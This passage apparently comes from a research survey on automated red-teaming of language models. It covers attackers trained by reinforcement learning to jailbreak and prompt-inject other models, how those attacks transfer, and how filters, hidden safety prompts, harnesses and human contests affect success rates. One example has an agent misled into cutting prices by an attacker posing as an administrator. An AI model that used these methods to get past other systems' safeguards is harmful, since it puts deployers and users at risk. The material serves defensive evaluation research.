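| Qwen3-8B, structured prompt | 30.6% | 37.0% | 40.3% | 30.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 49.7% | 54.3% | 64.3% | 51.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.6% | 52.2% | 55.8% | 45.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1, structured prompt | 50.3% | 54.3% | 64.3% | 50.7% |

Zhou and colleagues emphasise that their small attacker surpassed R1, but it did so only when R1 had an ordinary prompt. The small attacker had been trained on reasoning in the structured format, and when R1 used the structured prompt too, the two were practically tied. The half-point difference between them is not meaningful, because the agents refused only about half of the 384 test tasks to begin with.

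Still, training the 8-billion-parameter model added about 21 points, while switching from the untrained model to R1 with the same structured prompt added about 20. The trained model also wrote only about a third as much text as R1, so each attack took much less compute.

Size still mattered after the training, since the small attacker learned from a large one. R1 also did better than the small attacker against agents whose tools had never appeared in the small attacker's training. A general model may therefore be the better choice for an unfamiliar kind of victim.

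An attacker can also succeed more often, at the same size, if it reasons before writing an attack. Zhou and colleagues ran the untrained Qwen3-8B with and without its reasoning mode. Reasoning raised its success rate from 20.7% to 25.9% against GPT-5-mini, from 17.6% to 25.5% against GPT-5 and from 23.3% to 36.8% against o4-mini.

Large reasoning models can be effective attackers without special training. In *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents* (2025), Hagendorff and colleagues had four of them, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 3 Mini and Qwen3 235B, try to jailbreak other models through conversation. The survey *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024) gives their overall success rate as 97.14%. Outsiders can't retrain Gemini or Grok to remove refusals, as Panfilov and colleagues did with open models, so refusal training evidently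 doesn't always stop a commercial model from attacking others. However, an overall rate for four attackers can't show how success depends on their size.

The same survey describes trained attackers with as few as 1 billion parameters that jailbroke much larger models, and researchers have since trained a 4-billion-parameter attacker to break frontier models. Panfilov and colleagues anticipated that their formula would underestimate trained attackers, because a model's general test score doesn't change much when it learns to jailbreak others. In 2025, they thought such attackers usually transferred poorly to newer victims. SIRAJ is a partial exception. Its attacker trained only against GPT-5-mini and also worked against GPT-5 and o4-mini, but all three victims come from OpenAI.

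### Varying the attacker and reporting the curve

No single ratio of attacker size to victim size is enough for every experiment. Parameter count also doesn't measure the computing power an attack uses well. DeepSeek-R1, for example, uses only a small part of its 671 billion parameters for each token. An experiment with only one attacker can't show whether a victim withstood the attack because it was robust or because the attacker was weak.

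It's better to run several attackers of different sizes and report the success rate for each. *Reject, Remember, Retry* (2026) does a minimal version of this, with a smaller and a larger Mistral model attacking six victims, a large and a small model from each of three families. One fixed judge scores all the results. Two attackers are enough to show that size matters, but not whether a larger one would do better. The attack's supporting model also changes with the attacker, so the comparison is between two complete systems.

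A more informative design would use four or five attackers from one family, such as Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 7, 32 and 72 billion parameters. Keeping to one family reduces differences in training, though it doesn't eliminate them. The researchers should then:

1. Measure each attacker's general ability after any modification, and plot success against both ability and parameter count.
2. Record refusals and badly formatted attempts separately from attacks that the victim resisted.
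3. Give every attacker the same prompt, number of attempts, reasoning budget and feedback, and use the same final judge.
4. Add a strong attacker from another family, to check that the curve isn't peculiar to the first.
5. Add a small attacker with specialised training, and compare it with the untrained model it started from.
6. Draw a separate curve for each victim.

Testing four attackers against nine victims, with 100 requests and 25 attempts per request, takes 90,000 attempts. A team that can't run that many could test all four attackers on three varied victims, which takes 30,000 attempts, and only the strongest attacker on the other six, which takes another 15,000.

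If the success rate is still rising with attacker size at the largest attacker tested, the measured rate is a lower bound, and a more capable adversary would probably do better. If the rate has levelled off well below 100%, a larger attacker using the same method probably won't do much better, but a different method or specialised training might still help.

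## What changes when an attacker is trained against several victims?

A trained attacker's success depends heavily on which victim it was trained against. If every attack on the victim fails, the attacker gets no signal about how to improve. If attacks succeed too easily, the attacker may learn tricks that fail on every other model. Training against several victims can help with both problems, but it also leaves fewer models that can count as held out, because each victim used in training has influenced the attack.

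### Learning from success and failure

In reinforcement learning, a model tries something, receives a reward, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned a high one. Most of the attackers below learn through a version called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation):

1. The attacker writes several attacks for one test case, for example eight prompt injections with the same goal.
2. The training program sends each attack to the victim and gives a reward of 1 for a success and 0 for a failure.
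3. It compares each reward with the average for the group.
4. It adjusts the attacker's weights so that above-average attacks become more likely and below-average ones less likely.

The adjustment for each attack depends on its advantage:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / σ

Here rᵢ is the reward for attack i, and r̄ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. If one attack in eight succeeds, its advantage is 2.65 and that of each failure is −0.38. Step 4 requires only the attacker's gradients, which the researchers can compute because they hold its weights. The method uses only the victim's answers, so it also works on a commercial service.

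If all eight attacks fail, every reward equals the average, every advantage is zero, and the attacker learns nothing. The same happens if all eight succeed. For an attack that succeeds with probability s, the chance that a group of K attempts contains both a success and a failure is:

1 − (1 − s)ᴷ − sᴷ

The chance that eight independent attempts include both a success and a failure is about 0.8% when each attempt has a success probability of 0.001, 34% at 0.05, 99% at 0.5 and 0.8% again at 0.999. A victim against which attacks almost always succeed is therefore as little use for training as one against which they almost always fail.

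### When successes are rare

*PISmith* (Yin, Geng and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways in which plain GRPO goes wrong when successes are rare. The attacker may copy the few attacks that worked until all its attempts look alike, which stops it from finding better ones. Even if it keeps exploring, the many failures can outweigh the few successes in training.

PISmith rewards variety when the attacks become too similar and gives rare successes extra weight. The researchers tested it on Meta-SecAlign-8B, an open model trained to resist prompt injection. Averaged over 13 benchmarks, single attempts succeeded 5% of the time with plain GRPO, 9% with only the extra weight, 57% with only the reward for variety, and 87% with both.

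An attacker's success also depends on the variety of its training cases. Adding a second collection of tasks to the training raised PISmith's ASR@10 against agents based on GPT-5-nano from 38% to 75%. A victim may therefore seem robust only because of a gap in the attacker's training data.

PISmith still needs an occasional success. AutoInject, the method in *Learning to Inject* (Chen, Zhang and Tramèr, 2026), tries to learn from failures as well. A feedback model compares each new attack with the best one so far and estimates which is more likely to work, so two failed attacks get different rewards. Without this feedback, success on banking tasks fell from 36.57% to 25.00% against GPT-5-nano, but only from 97.69% to 95.14% against the weaker GPT-4.1-nano. However, the feedback comes from GPT-4o-mini, not from the victim, so the attacker may partly learn to produce attacks that GPT-4o-mini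 judges likely to work.

### Training on an easy victim and a hard one together

Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails*, add a second, easier victim, which gives the attacker its first successes. Their method, RL-Hammer, sends every attack to both models and rewards it according to the share of them it succeeds against. With equal weights, an attack earns 1 for succeeding against both, 0.5 for one and 0 for neither.

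The attacker was trained on an easy and a hard victim together because training on the hard victim alone gave it no signal, while training on the easy one alone made it too specialised. Partway through training, however, an attacker trained only on the easy victim occasionally found an attack that also worked on the hard one. Joint training rewards such attacks when they appear.

An attacker trained only against Llama 3.1 8B never succeeded against GPT-4o, while one trained against both models succeeded in 98% of cases. The table shows how several of these attackers performed against other victims, with 100 test cases each. All of them were also trained against Llama 3.1 8B.

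| Other training victims | GPT-5 | GPT-5-mini | Claude 4 Sonnet | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 13% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 7% | 38% | 0% | 56% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0% | 92% | 2% | 7% | 4% |
| GPT-5-mini and GPT-5 | 72% | 29% | 17% | 6% | 18% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0% | 5% | 10% | 10% | 92% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0% | 2% | 77% | 8% | 24% |

Each attacker did far better on a victim from its own training than on most others. The attacker trained on GPT-5-mini never succeeded against GPT-5, even though the two models are closely related. Adding GPT-5 to the training allowed the attacker to succeed against it, but success against GPT-5-mini fell from 92% to 29%. An attacker trained against several victims may have to give up attacks that work very well on only one of them.

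Joint training can also stall. If the attacker beats the easy victim every time but has never beaten the hard one, all eight attacks earn 0.5, every advantage is zero, and learning stops. The easy victim helps only if an attack that works on it also happens to work on the hard one.

### A sequence of harder victims

In their September 2026 study, Yin and colleagues trained an attacker on one victim after another in order of increasing difficulty, a form of curriculum learning. They trained the attacker, a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters, with PISmith at every stage. The test cases came from AgentDyn, a benchmark of 560 prompt injection cases for agents that handle shopping, code repositories and everyday tasks. The table shows ASR@10 against two commercial OpenAI models, of which Terra is the more robust.

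| Training victims | GPT-5.6-Luna | GPT-5.6-Terra |
|---|---|---|
| Only the victim tested | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| The victim tested and Llama 3.1 8B jointly (RL-Hammer) | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini, then Luna | 1.4% | not reported |
| GPT-5-nano, then Luna | 87.5% | not reported |
| GPT-5-nano, then Terra | not reported | 1.6% |
| GPT-5-nano, then Luna, then Terra | 93.8% | 45.0% |

Training an attacker against an easier victim before a harder one did not always work. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-nano are both much easier victims than Luna, but only training against GPT-5-nano prepared the attacker for Luna. The researchers' explanation is that, at the start of each stage, the attacker must already succeed occasionally against the next victim.

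They checked this before the Terra stage by freezing two attackers and letting each make ten attempts at each of the 180 training cases. The attacker trained only on GPT-5-nano failed all 1,800 times. The one also trained on Luna succeeded in 1.9% of attempts and at least once in 6.1% of cases, which works out to about 34 successes across 11 cases. The attack was weak, but it produced enough successes for PISmith to train on.

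The attacks suggest why GPT-4o-mini was such bad preparation. The attacker trained on it learned to contradict the user's request openly, which works on a weak model but which stronger models learn to reject. Training on GPT-5-nano led to a less confrontational style, which the attacker refined on Luna and Terra. A good intermediate victim therefore has to resist the crude attacks that the final victim would resist, but not much more.

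The experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of a victim's difficulty from the effect of its similarity to the GPT-5.6 models. GPT-5-nano is closer to those models in generation than GPT-4o-mini is, and may share more of their safety training. Testing an equally robust victim from another developer would help distinguish the two explanations. The successful run also had one more stage of training than the run that skipped Luna, although extra training on Terra probably wouldn't have helped an attacker with almost no successes to learn from.

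The attacker had also trained on the benchmark's code-repository cases, and the 45.0% covers the whole benchmark, including those cases. Based on the rates for each part, ASR@10 against Terra was 58.3% on the training cases and 38.7% on the other 380.

### Results on victims outside the sequence

Yin and colleagues then froze the final attacker and ran it against six models it had never trained on. ASR@10 ranged from 21.8% to 95.4%. Before training, the same Qwen model scored 0% on five of them and 0.2% on the sixth. An appendix adds a seventh victim, GPT-5.6-Sol, which was too expensive to train against. The last column below is calculated from the published rates and leaves out the cases used in training.

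| Victim | All 560 cases | 380 new cases |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 95.4% | 95.8% |
| Qwen3.6-27B with the SecOPD defence | 87.1% | 90.5% |
| GPT-6-Luna | 47.3% | 31.8% |
| Muse-Spark-1.2 | 35.5% | 30.5% |
| GLM-5.3-flash | 22.3% | 12.1% |
| Gemini-3.6-flash | 21.8% | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 7.3% | 2.9% |

The attacks transfer, but unevenly. Much of the success against GPT-6-Luna and GLM, and most of it against Sol, came on familiar cases. Against DeepSeek and Qwen, the attacker did as well on new cases as on familiar ones. It succeeded least often against Sol, even though Sol comes from the same family as two of the training victims, so robustness mattered more here than model family.

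The attacker is also a useful starting point for further training. After another stage of training against Muse-Spark-1.2, its ASR@10 on that model rose from 35.5% to 82.3%. On the newer Muse-Spark-1.3, which it had never trained on, the rate rose from 22.0% to 73.9%. Meta had reported that the newer version was better at resisting prompt injection.

### Victims that learn alongside the attacker

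OpenAI trained GPT-Red against victims that were learning at the same time. In each round, the system picks a task and a victim (Wallace et al., July 2026). GPT-Red tries out attacks on that victim and submits one, earning a reward if the attack is valid and succeeds. The victim earns a reward for resisting the attack and finishing the user's task. Training then updates both models' weights.

Training the attacker and its victims together produces a curriculum without anyone having to choose the stages. When the victims learned to resist one kind of attack, GPT-Red succeeded less often until it found another. In a smaller experiment, later versions of the attacker were better than earlier ones against nearly all versions of the victim, including old ones, so the attacker had not forgotten how to beat its earlier opponents.

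In preliminary runs by Wallace and colleagues, attackers trained against only one victim often ended up using a narrow range of strategies. Training the attacker while the victim stayed fixed had a similar effect, and the attacker did well against that victim but worse against others. Wallace and colleagues give no figures for either finding. They also found that adding more victims, particularly ones that resist different kinds of attack, encouraged the attacker to look for each victim's own weaknesses.

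The researchers trained an early version of the attacker against nine frozen victims, then replayed the attacks found on each victim against the other eight. The attacks often worked on some victims and failed on others, which the researchers take as evidence that the attacker had learned to tailor its attacks. An attacker can therefore be good against many models even if its individual attacks transfer poorly, because it writes a different attack for each model.

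Failed replays don't prove tailoring, though, because attacks that broke a weak victim will tend to fail on a strong one even if the attacker treats all victims alike. Two victims that each resist the attacks that broke the other would be better evidence. The comparison also needs replays on the original victim as a baseline.

Variety can also come from the training method. *Stable-GFlowNet* (2026) trains an attacker on a single victim with a method designed to find many different successful attacks. To check how wide a range these attacks covered, the study trained a victim on them, and only 0.03% of an older method's attacks then succeeded. When it trained the victim on the older method's attacks instead, 22.53% of Stable-GFlowNet's attacks succeeded. Stable-GFlowNet's attacks also worked fairly well on models the attacker had not trained on.

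For the full version of GPT-Red, OpenAI started from GPT-5.5 and used about as much computing power as it uses for the reinforcement learning of a production model. Wallace and colleagues tested several kinds of generalisation:

- **Other model versions.** They replayed attacks from the training run on held-out GPT models. The attacks succeeded up to nearly twice as often on earlier GPT-5 models.
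- **New scenarios.** They took scenarios from Dziemian and colleagues' competition, with GPT-5.1 as the victim. GPT-Red found working attacks in far more of them than either the human participants or GPT-5.5.
- **A new way of working.** GPT-Red attacked a coding agent based on GPT-5.4 mini in ten held-out data-theft scenarios, and could carry lessons from one to the next. GPT-5.5 did about as well on the easy scenarios but stalled on the harder ones.

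These results show that GPT-Red can handle new situations, but every victim came from OpenAI and GPT-Red began as an OpenAI model, so they are weak evidence of how it would do against another developer's models. GPT-Red can also query the victim during the test, so its success comes from adapting to the victim as well as from what it learned beforehand.

Victims can also be trained on an attacker's attacks, and their resistance to that attacker is then weak evidence that they would resist an unfamiliar one. After OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks, GPT-Red succeeded in less than 4% of attempts in the competition scenarios. Yin and colleagues' much smaller attacker succeeded in 18.3% of single attempts against GPT-5.6-Terra and 69.6% against GPT-5.6-Luna. The benchmarks differ, so the rates aren't directly comparable.

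### When source and victim differ in robustness

It seems natural that an attacker able to beat a strong victim should also beat a weak one. Limbach and colleagues found that this isn't always so. Their method, IHO (Indirect Harmfulness Optimization), trains an attacker to write jailbreak prompts in repeated cycles:

1. The attacker writes many prompts for each harmful request, and the victim answers them.
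2. A judge scores each answer between 0 and 1 for harmfulness.
3. For each request, the program pairs the highest-scoring prompts with the lowest-scoring ones.
4. It trains the attacker to prefer the better prompt in each pair, then starts again with the improved attacker.

Because the scores are graded, the attacker can learn from answers that fall short of success. The researchers count an answer as a success if it scores above 0.8, but a prompt can be the better one in a pair if its answer scores at least 0.35. The attacker still can't learn from a victim that refuses everything.

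Limbach and colleagues trained a separate attacker on each victim and tested it on the others, using new requests. In the resulting transfer matrix, success was highest when an attacker was tested on the victim it was trained on, and stayed high between victims of similar robustness. It fell when robustness differed a lot. Attackers trained on weak victims did poorly on robust ones, as one would expect, and attackers trained on robust victims lost some of their success on weak ones. The researchers attribute this second loss to the attackers having adapted to defences that the weak victims lacked.

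Another possible reason is that the attacker learns to write prompts for less harmful content. The researchers suspect this happened in a side experiment, where they used the same method to train PAIR's attacker model against the Circuit Breakers version of Llama 3 8B. The average harmfulness of the answers rose, but fewer requests produced an answer with harmfulness above 0.8. Such an attacker would also do worse on weak victims, which would have given more harmful answers to bolder prompts.

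Shared base models may also explain part of the pattern. Several of the robust victims are versions of Llama 3 8B with different defences, so some victims with similar robustness also have the same base model.

Other studies found a smaller penalty. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) reports that training on a relatively strong victim, GPT-4.1, produced attacks that worked better on unfamiliar models. Yin and colleagues' attacker got better against Luna after moving on to the more robust Terra. One difference is that their attacker had already learned to beat weaker victims. Another is that it was rewarded only if the agent carried out the exact assigned task, so milder results earned nothing.

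In *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (2026), the attacker mainly learns which ready-made ingredients to combine. After training on Llama 3 70B, it was 86% as successful against Mistral 7B as an attacker trained on Mistral itself. A more aggressive version was 98% as successful. A learned choice of general strategies may transfer to other models more easily than a way of writing tuned to one model.

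AutoInject also transfers attacks from a fairly strong source model to other victims. Chen and colleagues optimised attack texts against GPT-5-nano on five banking tasks, then tested them on eight different cases. Their five listed victims include GPT-5-nano itself, where the success rate was 10.0%. The rate was higher on the four new victims: 15.0% on Gemini 2.0 Flash, 20.0% on GPT-4.1-nano, 48.3% on GPT-4o-mini and 55.8% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. RL-Hammer, also trained on GPT-5-nano, did better than AutoInject on that model, at 25.0%, but worse on the other four.

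Eight cases is a very small sample, and the choice of cases greatly affected the results. In a second test, with one fixed goal across 16 banking tasks, AutoInject succeeded on Gemini 2.5 Flash 1.7% of the time. The two methods also differ in what they transfer, since AutoInject reuses finished text while RL-Hammer's attacker writes new text for each case.

### Which victims are still hidden after training?

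A victim can be hidden in the sense that the attacker has no access to its weights, or in the sense that it played no part in building the attack. If the attacker trains on a victim at all, that victim is hidden only in the first sense.

| Training | Where the first successes come from | Main weakness | Which models are still held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| One victim | That victim | No signal if it is too strong, narrow attacks if it is too weak | All others |
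| Several victims jointly | The easiest victim | Learning can stop once the attacker beats only the easy ones | Those outside the group |
| Several in succession | Each victim in turn | Each stage must prepare the attacker for the next | Those outside the sequence that didn't help to choose it |
| Victims that also learn | The victims before they improve | Victims become used to this particular attacker | Those that trained neither with the attacker nor on its attacks |

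The 45.0% against Terra is therefore a black-box result but not a transfer result. In Yin and colleagues' experiments, ASR@10 against Terra on the 180 training cases rose from 6.1% just before the attacker trained on that model to 58.3% afterwards. The 6.1% estimates what an outsider could do after practising on other models, while the 58.3% applies to an outsider who can also make a very large number of attempts against Terra and learn whether each one worked.

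Wen and colleagues' settings imply about 99,000 attacks per training run (310 goals, eight attempts at each, repeated 40 times), and joint training sends each one to both victims.

Choosing the sequence of victims can also reveal information about the final victim, even if the attacker never trains on it. Before each stage, the researchers test attacks on the next victim and use the result to decide which model to use. A team that wants to keep Terra held out should therefore run these tests on another model of similar strength.

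It is unclear how much the order of the victims matters in itself. Yin and colleagues compared their sequence with joint training on Terra and Llama 3.1 8B, but not with joint training on GPT-5-nano, Luna and Terra, so the advantage of the sequence might come from its better choice of victims. Researchers could check this by training one attacker on all three at once and another on the same three in order, with the same total number of queries, and testing both on models that neither was trained against.

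## Do results on a test set of victims hold for deployed systems?

Companies that sell access to a model usually add filters, instructions and software to it, and they can change any of these without telling users. Most experiments on victim sets leave these additions out, so the success rates they report may be higher or lower than those against the deployed service.

| Addition | What it does | A test without it tends to |
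|---|---|---|
| Undisclosed filters | Block harmful prompts or answers | Overstate the risk |
| Hidden prompts | Give the model standing safety instructions | Overstate the risk, at least from attacks that don't adapt |
| Tools and agent software | Let the model act, and run code of their own | Understate the risk |
| Account bans | Cut off users who send suspicious queries | Overstate the risk from attacks that need many attempts |
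| Silent updates | Change the model or its defences under the same name | Err in either direction |

### Filters

Limbach and colleagues measured the effect of a filter by attacking Qwen2.5-7B alone and then behind PolyGuard, which checks prompts and answers and replaces harmful answers with a fixed refusal. The table shows success on 40 new requests, with 512 attempts at each.

| Attack | No filter | Filter |
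|---|---|---|
| IHO | 97% | 65% |
| Jailbreak-R1 | 88% | 55% |
| PAIR | 85% | 23% |
| Best-of-N | 60% | 12% |

Adding a filter to the victim cut the success rates of IHO and Jailbreak-R1, which both use a specially trained attacker, by a third or slightly more. It cut those of PAIR and Best-of-N by about three-quarters. No single correction factor therefore converts a success rate on a bare model into one for a filtered model. IHO also used a separate attacker for each version of the victim, so it could learn to get past the filter.

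Unlike in that experiment, the researchers didn't know which filter they were facing when they tested GLM-5.3-Flash, where an undisclosed classifier rejected some of their requests. The IHO attacker trained on Qwen2.5-32B succeeded on 92.5% of requests within 128 attempts, about the same as its 90% against Qwen itself within 512. Jailbreak-R1 succeeded on 22.5% against GLM, compared with 78% against Qwen, and Inpainting on 27.5%, compared with 53%. A laboratory test on Qwen would have predicted IHO's success against GLM well but greatly overestimated that of the other two, although the smaller number of attempts may explain part of their drop.

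The attacker trained on GLM itself did slightly worse, at 85.0%. The percentages are consistent with a test of 40 requests, and if so, the two attackers differed by only three requests. The success rate against GLM remained high after the researchers corrected it for judge error.

### Account bans

A real attacker may lose the account long before the 512th attempt, as Limbach and colleagues lost theirs at OpenAI during preliminary tests. Laboratory tests therefore overstate the risk from attacks that need hundreds of attempts. Bans do much less to stop someone who practises on a downloaded model and sends only a few finished prompts. The attacker trained on Qwen, for example, needed no access to GLM until the final test.

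If researchers can test only the services that don't ban them, the published success rates leave out the companies that monitor their users most closely. A high success rate against GLM is therefore weak evidence that the same attack would work on OpenAI's service.

### Hidden prompts

Companies usually place hidden instructions before the user's message. The AI company Reflection tested one such instruction on its own model, Beam, and ten others. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Reflection instructed the agent to treat its tools' output as data and ignore any commands in it. The attack was one fixed prompt injection, used on every model. For each model and setting, Reflection ran it 949 times on one set of tasks, MirrorDojo, and 560 times on another, MirrorDyn.

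| Model | MirrorDojo, without → with instruction | MirrorDyn, without → with instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Inkling 1T | 43.4% → 1.1% | 45.4% → 4.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 32.5% → 5.2% | 38.6% → 11.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 17.9% → 0.5% | 10.0% → 0.7% |
| Muse Glimmer | 3.0% → 0.0% | 17.0% → 0.5% |
| Beam | 3.1% → 0.3% | 3.6% → 0.0% |

A hidden safety instruction of a few sentences prevented most of the successful attacks, and no model's performance on ordinary tasks fell by more than about 5 points. The instruction also changed which of the 11 models was most vulnerable on both sets of tasks, from Inkling to GPT-OSS. A comparison of models without safety instructions may therefore mislead someone choosing a model for a product that has its own.

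The instruction may look stronger than it is because the attack was fixed. An attacker who knew about the instruction could write an injection to get around it, and the report says it didn't test this. In 2025, Nasr and colleagues tested twelve defences that had looked nearly perfect against fixed attacks. Attacks adapted to these defences raised the success rate from nearly 0% to over 90%, according to *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026).

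Hidden prompts can help against harmful requests from users too. Anthropic found that the safety instructions on its claude.ai website improved how a recent Claude model handled such requests. But business customers can also write hidden prompts, and some will be careless. Reflection tried ten developer prompts designed to undermine Beam's safety training, and they appeared to make the model refuse less often.

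### Tools and agent software

A model that resists attacks in one role may be much weaker in another. In the prompt injection contest that Dziemian and colleagues describe, 8.9% of attempts succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro when it called tools through text, and 16.2% when it operated a computer through screenshots. Across all models, attempts succeeded more often against text tool use (4.82%) than against computer use (3.13%), and least often against coding agents (2.51%).

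Attackers can also target the harness, the software that runs the model and carries out its tool calls, instead of the model itself. *A Blind Trust, the Bloody Thrust* (2026) examines attackers who control an update to this software. The update adds a command that the harness runs when a routine event occurs, such as a tool call. The model influences whether the event happens, but the attack doesn't depend on how it responds to anything the attacker wrote.

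The study tested seven harnesses with several models in each. In Codex CLI, OpenClaw and Claude Code, the attack success rate varied little between models, with a standard deviation of at most 2.5 percentage points. In OpenHarness, it ranged from 62.5% to 85.0%. Testing the models without a harness would miss this risk completely, and switching to a more robust model would do little to reduce it in the first three harnesses.

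### Which model answered?

A service may also pass a request to a model other than the one the user selected. *Behold Mythos!* reports that Claude Fable 5 has classifiers that flag requests about subjects such as cybersecurity and biology, and that the service can then refuse a flagged request or pass it to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that even professional testers couldn't readily tell which model they were getting.

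Such classifiers should flag harmful requests, so a jailbreak recorded as a success against Fable 5 may have broken Opus 4.8 instead, and a failure may show only that the classifier worked. Researchers who compare the two models need to record which one answered each request, or they may partly be comparing Opus with itself.

### From a simulation to a working vending machine

Wallace and colleagues tested whether GPT-Red could attack a real system after practising on a simulation of it. The victim was an Andon Labs agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It talked with customers on Slack, set prices and ordered stock. GPT-Red had the simulation and a description of the agent, but incomplete knowledge of the underlying model and software.

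The researchers gave GPT-Red three goals:

- cut the price of an expensive item to the minimum of $0.50;
- get the agent to order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50;
- cancel another customer's order.

GPT-Red tried many messages in the simulation, then achieved all three goals on the live agent by posing as a trusted administrator. The simulation was evidently close enough to the real system for the attack to transfer.

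This was a demonstration on one machine, so it gives no success rate for deployed agents in general. OpenAI also supplied the simulation, which an outsider would have had to build from guesses about the system. The weakness may lie as much in the shop's design as in the model, since checking administrators' identities outside the model would have stopped this attack.

Wallace and colleagues' other tests are further from real conditions. They acknowledge that GPT-Red's success rates in Dziemian and colleagues' contest scenarios are higher than a real attacker's would be, because those tests leave out the protections that OpenAI places around its models.

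### Altered images on 24 models

Nie and colleagues come closest to comparing laboratory models with commercial ones on the same attack. They altered 1,000 photographs so that a model would describe a different picture chosen by the attacker, and tested them on 24 models that accept images. Their method, O-Attack, computed the changes on three CLIP encoders without querying the victims, and changed no pixel value by more than 16 on a scale of 0 to 255. An attack succeeded if a judge model gave a similarity score above 0.5 to the victim's descriptions of the altered photograph and the chosen picture.

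| Attack | 10 "frontier commercial" models | 14 "widely used" models |
|---|---|---|
| M-Attack | 36.2% | 49.1% |
| MPCAttack | 64.6% | 71.5% |
| O-Attack | 77.1% | 81.7% |

All three attacks did worse on the commercial group, but the gap was only about 5 points for the strongest attack. The two groups don't cleanly separate commercial from open models, because the commercial group includes models with public weights, such as Qwen 3.5 and Kimi K2.5, and the other group includes Amazon's Nova 2. O-Attack's success rate averaged 81.4% on the four commercial victims that the researchers describe as proprietary (GPT-5.4, Claude 4.6, Gemini 3.1 and Grok). This is practically the same as on the 14 widely used models, so keeping the weights secret gave no visible protection.

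One reason may be that the attack gives a content filter little to detect, because the user uploads an ordinary-looking photograph and asks for a description. In a jailbreak, by contrast, harmful text has to pass any checks the company runs on the prompt and the answer.

The size of the permitted change to the image affected success much more than the type of victim did. On six commercial models, average success was 81.4% at 16 steps, 67.3% at 12 and 47.7% at 8. Lowering the limit from 16 steps to 8 affected some models more than others. Success fell from 77.2% to 52.0% against GPT-5.4 and from 79.7% to 25.0% against Kimi K2.5, so how the two models compare depends on the limit used.

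Nie and colleagues also tested two commercial models as filters for unsafe pictures. GPT-5.5 caught 76.3% of unsafe pictures before the alterations and 9.1% afterwards. Claude Opus 4.8 caught 65.7% before and 1.0% afterwards. A company that screens pictures with a similar model may be adding a filter with the same weakness as the model it protects. The experiment didn't test the filters that companies actually run, which may work differently.

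### Contests in which people attack the models

Public contests replace the simulated attacker with people, who can change their approach when a defence stops them. CAISI, the US government's centre for AI standards, argues in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* that this makes contests a better guide to real adversaries than fixed benchmarks. CAISI helped to analyse Dziemian and colleagues' contest.

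The security company Gray Swan ran that contest in late 2025 and a larger one in the spring. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) describes the earlier contest. Participants attacked anonymous agents that had simulated tools, directly through chat or by planting text in material the agents read. They could see how the agents behaved but not the models' weights. The success rates for individual models come from Gray Swan, and the transfer range from a talk, *Current State of AI Agent Security*.

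| | Zou and colleagues | Dziemian and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Attempts | 1.8 million | 272,000 |
| Successes | Over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Success per attempt, by model | 1.47% to 6.49% | 0.5% to 8.5% |
| Success of replayed attacks, by model | 15% to 50% | 2.5% to 53% |

In the earlier contest, participants eventually got every model to break its rules in every way they were asked to try. Planted text succeeded much more often (27.1%) than direct chat (5.7%). These two rates must use a different denominator from the rates in the table, because together they average 12.7% and no single model exceeded 6.49%, so the comparison between them is more informative than either rate alone.

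Zou and colleagues then selected 4,700 successful attacks and replayed them on 19 models. With one attack per scenario, the models broke the rules in 20% to 60% of scenarios, depending on the model. With 10 to 100 attacks per scenario, most models failed in nearly all of them. The attacks also worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, which hadn't been in the contest. As in Dziemian and colleagues' results, attacks that had worked on robust models transferred best. Models from the same developer, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, tended to share weaknesses.

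The contests differ from real attacks in ways that make attacking both easier and harder. Dziemian and colleagues' participants saw the agent's whole conversation up to the point of attack and knew which action they had to trigger. But they had only one turn to succeed, and their attack had to stay hidden from the user. The organisers switched off reasoning in most of the models, which may have made them easier to attack. When the researchers replayed the attacks on Kimi K2, 35% worked without reasoning and 30% with it.

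Dziemian and colleagues seem to overstate their results when they call them an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to single-turn attacks. The participants had more information than a real attacker, but GPT-Red later found working attacks in more of the same scenarios. Successes were also still accumulating at a roughly constant rate when the contest ended, so the participants hadn't run out of weaknesses to exploit.

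The success rate per attempt is also a poor measure of what the best attackers can do. One participant wrote a family of 63 nearly identical attacks that worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. A real adversary could copy such an attack without the skill to invent it.

### When old attacks stop working

Replayed attacks succeed less often as companies update their models. Of the attacks that Dziemian and colleagues replayed, 45% succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% against the newer Gemini 3 Pro. Kurakin and colleagues report that by the autumn of 2026, contest attacks succeeded less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. None of the human attacks from Dziemian and colleagues' contest succeeded when OpenAI reran them against GPT-5.6.

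These low rates are weaker evidence of safety than they look. Dziemian and colleagues gave each company the attacks that had worked on its own models, so later versions may have learned to resist those attacks in particular. Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind therefore built a stronger attacker, made up of teams of AI agents that try injections in parallel, share notes and study one another's best attempts. They tested it on 100 new scenarios against four versions of Gemini and several open models, and it still found successful attacks on the most robust ones. All the victims were much less resistant when the attacker was a more capable model.

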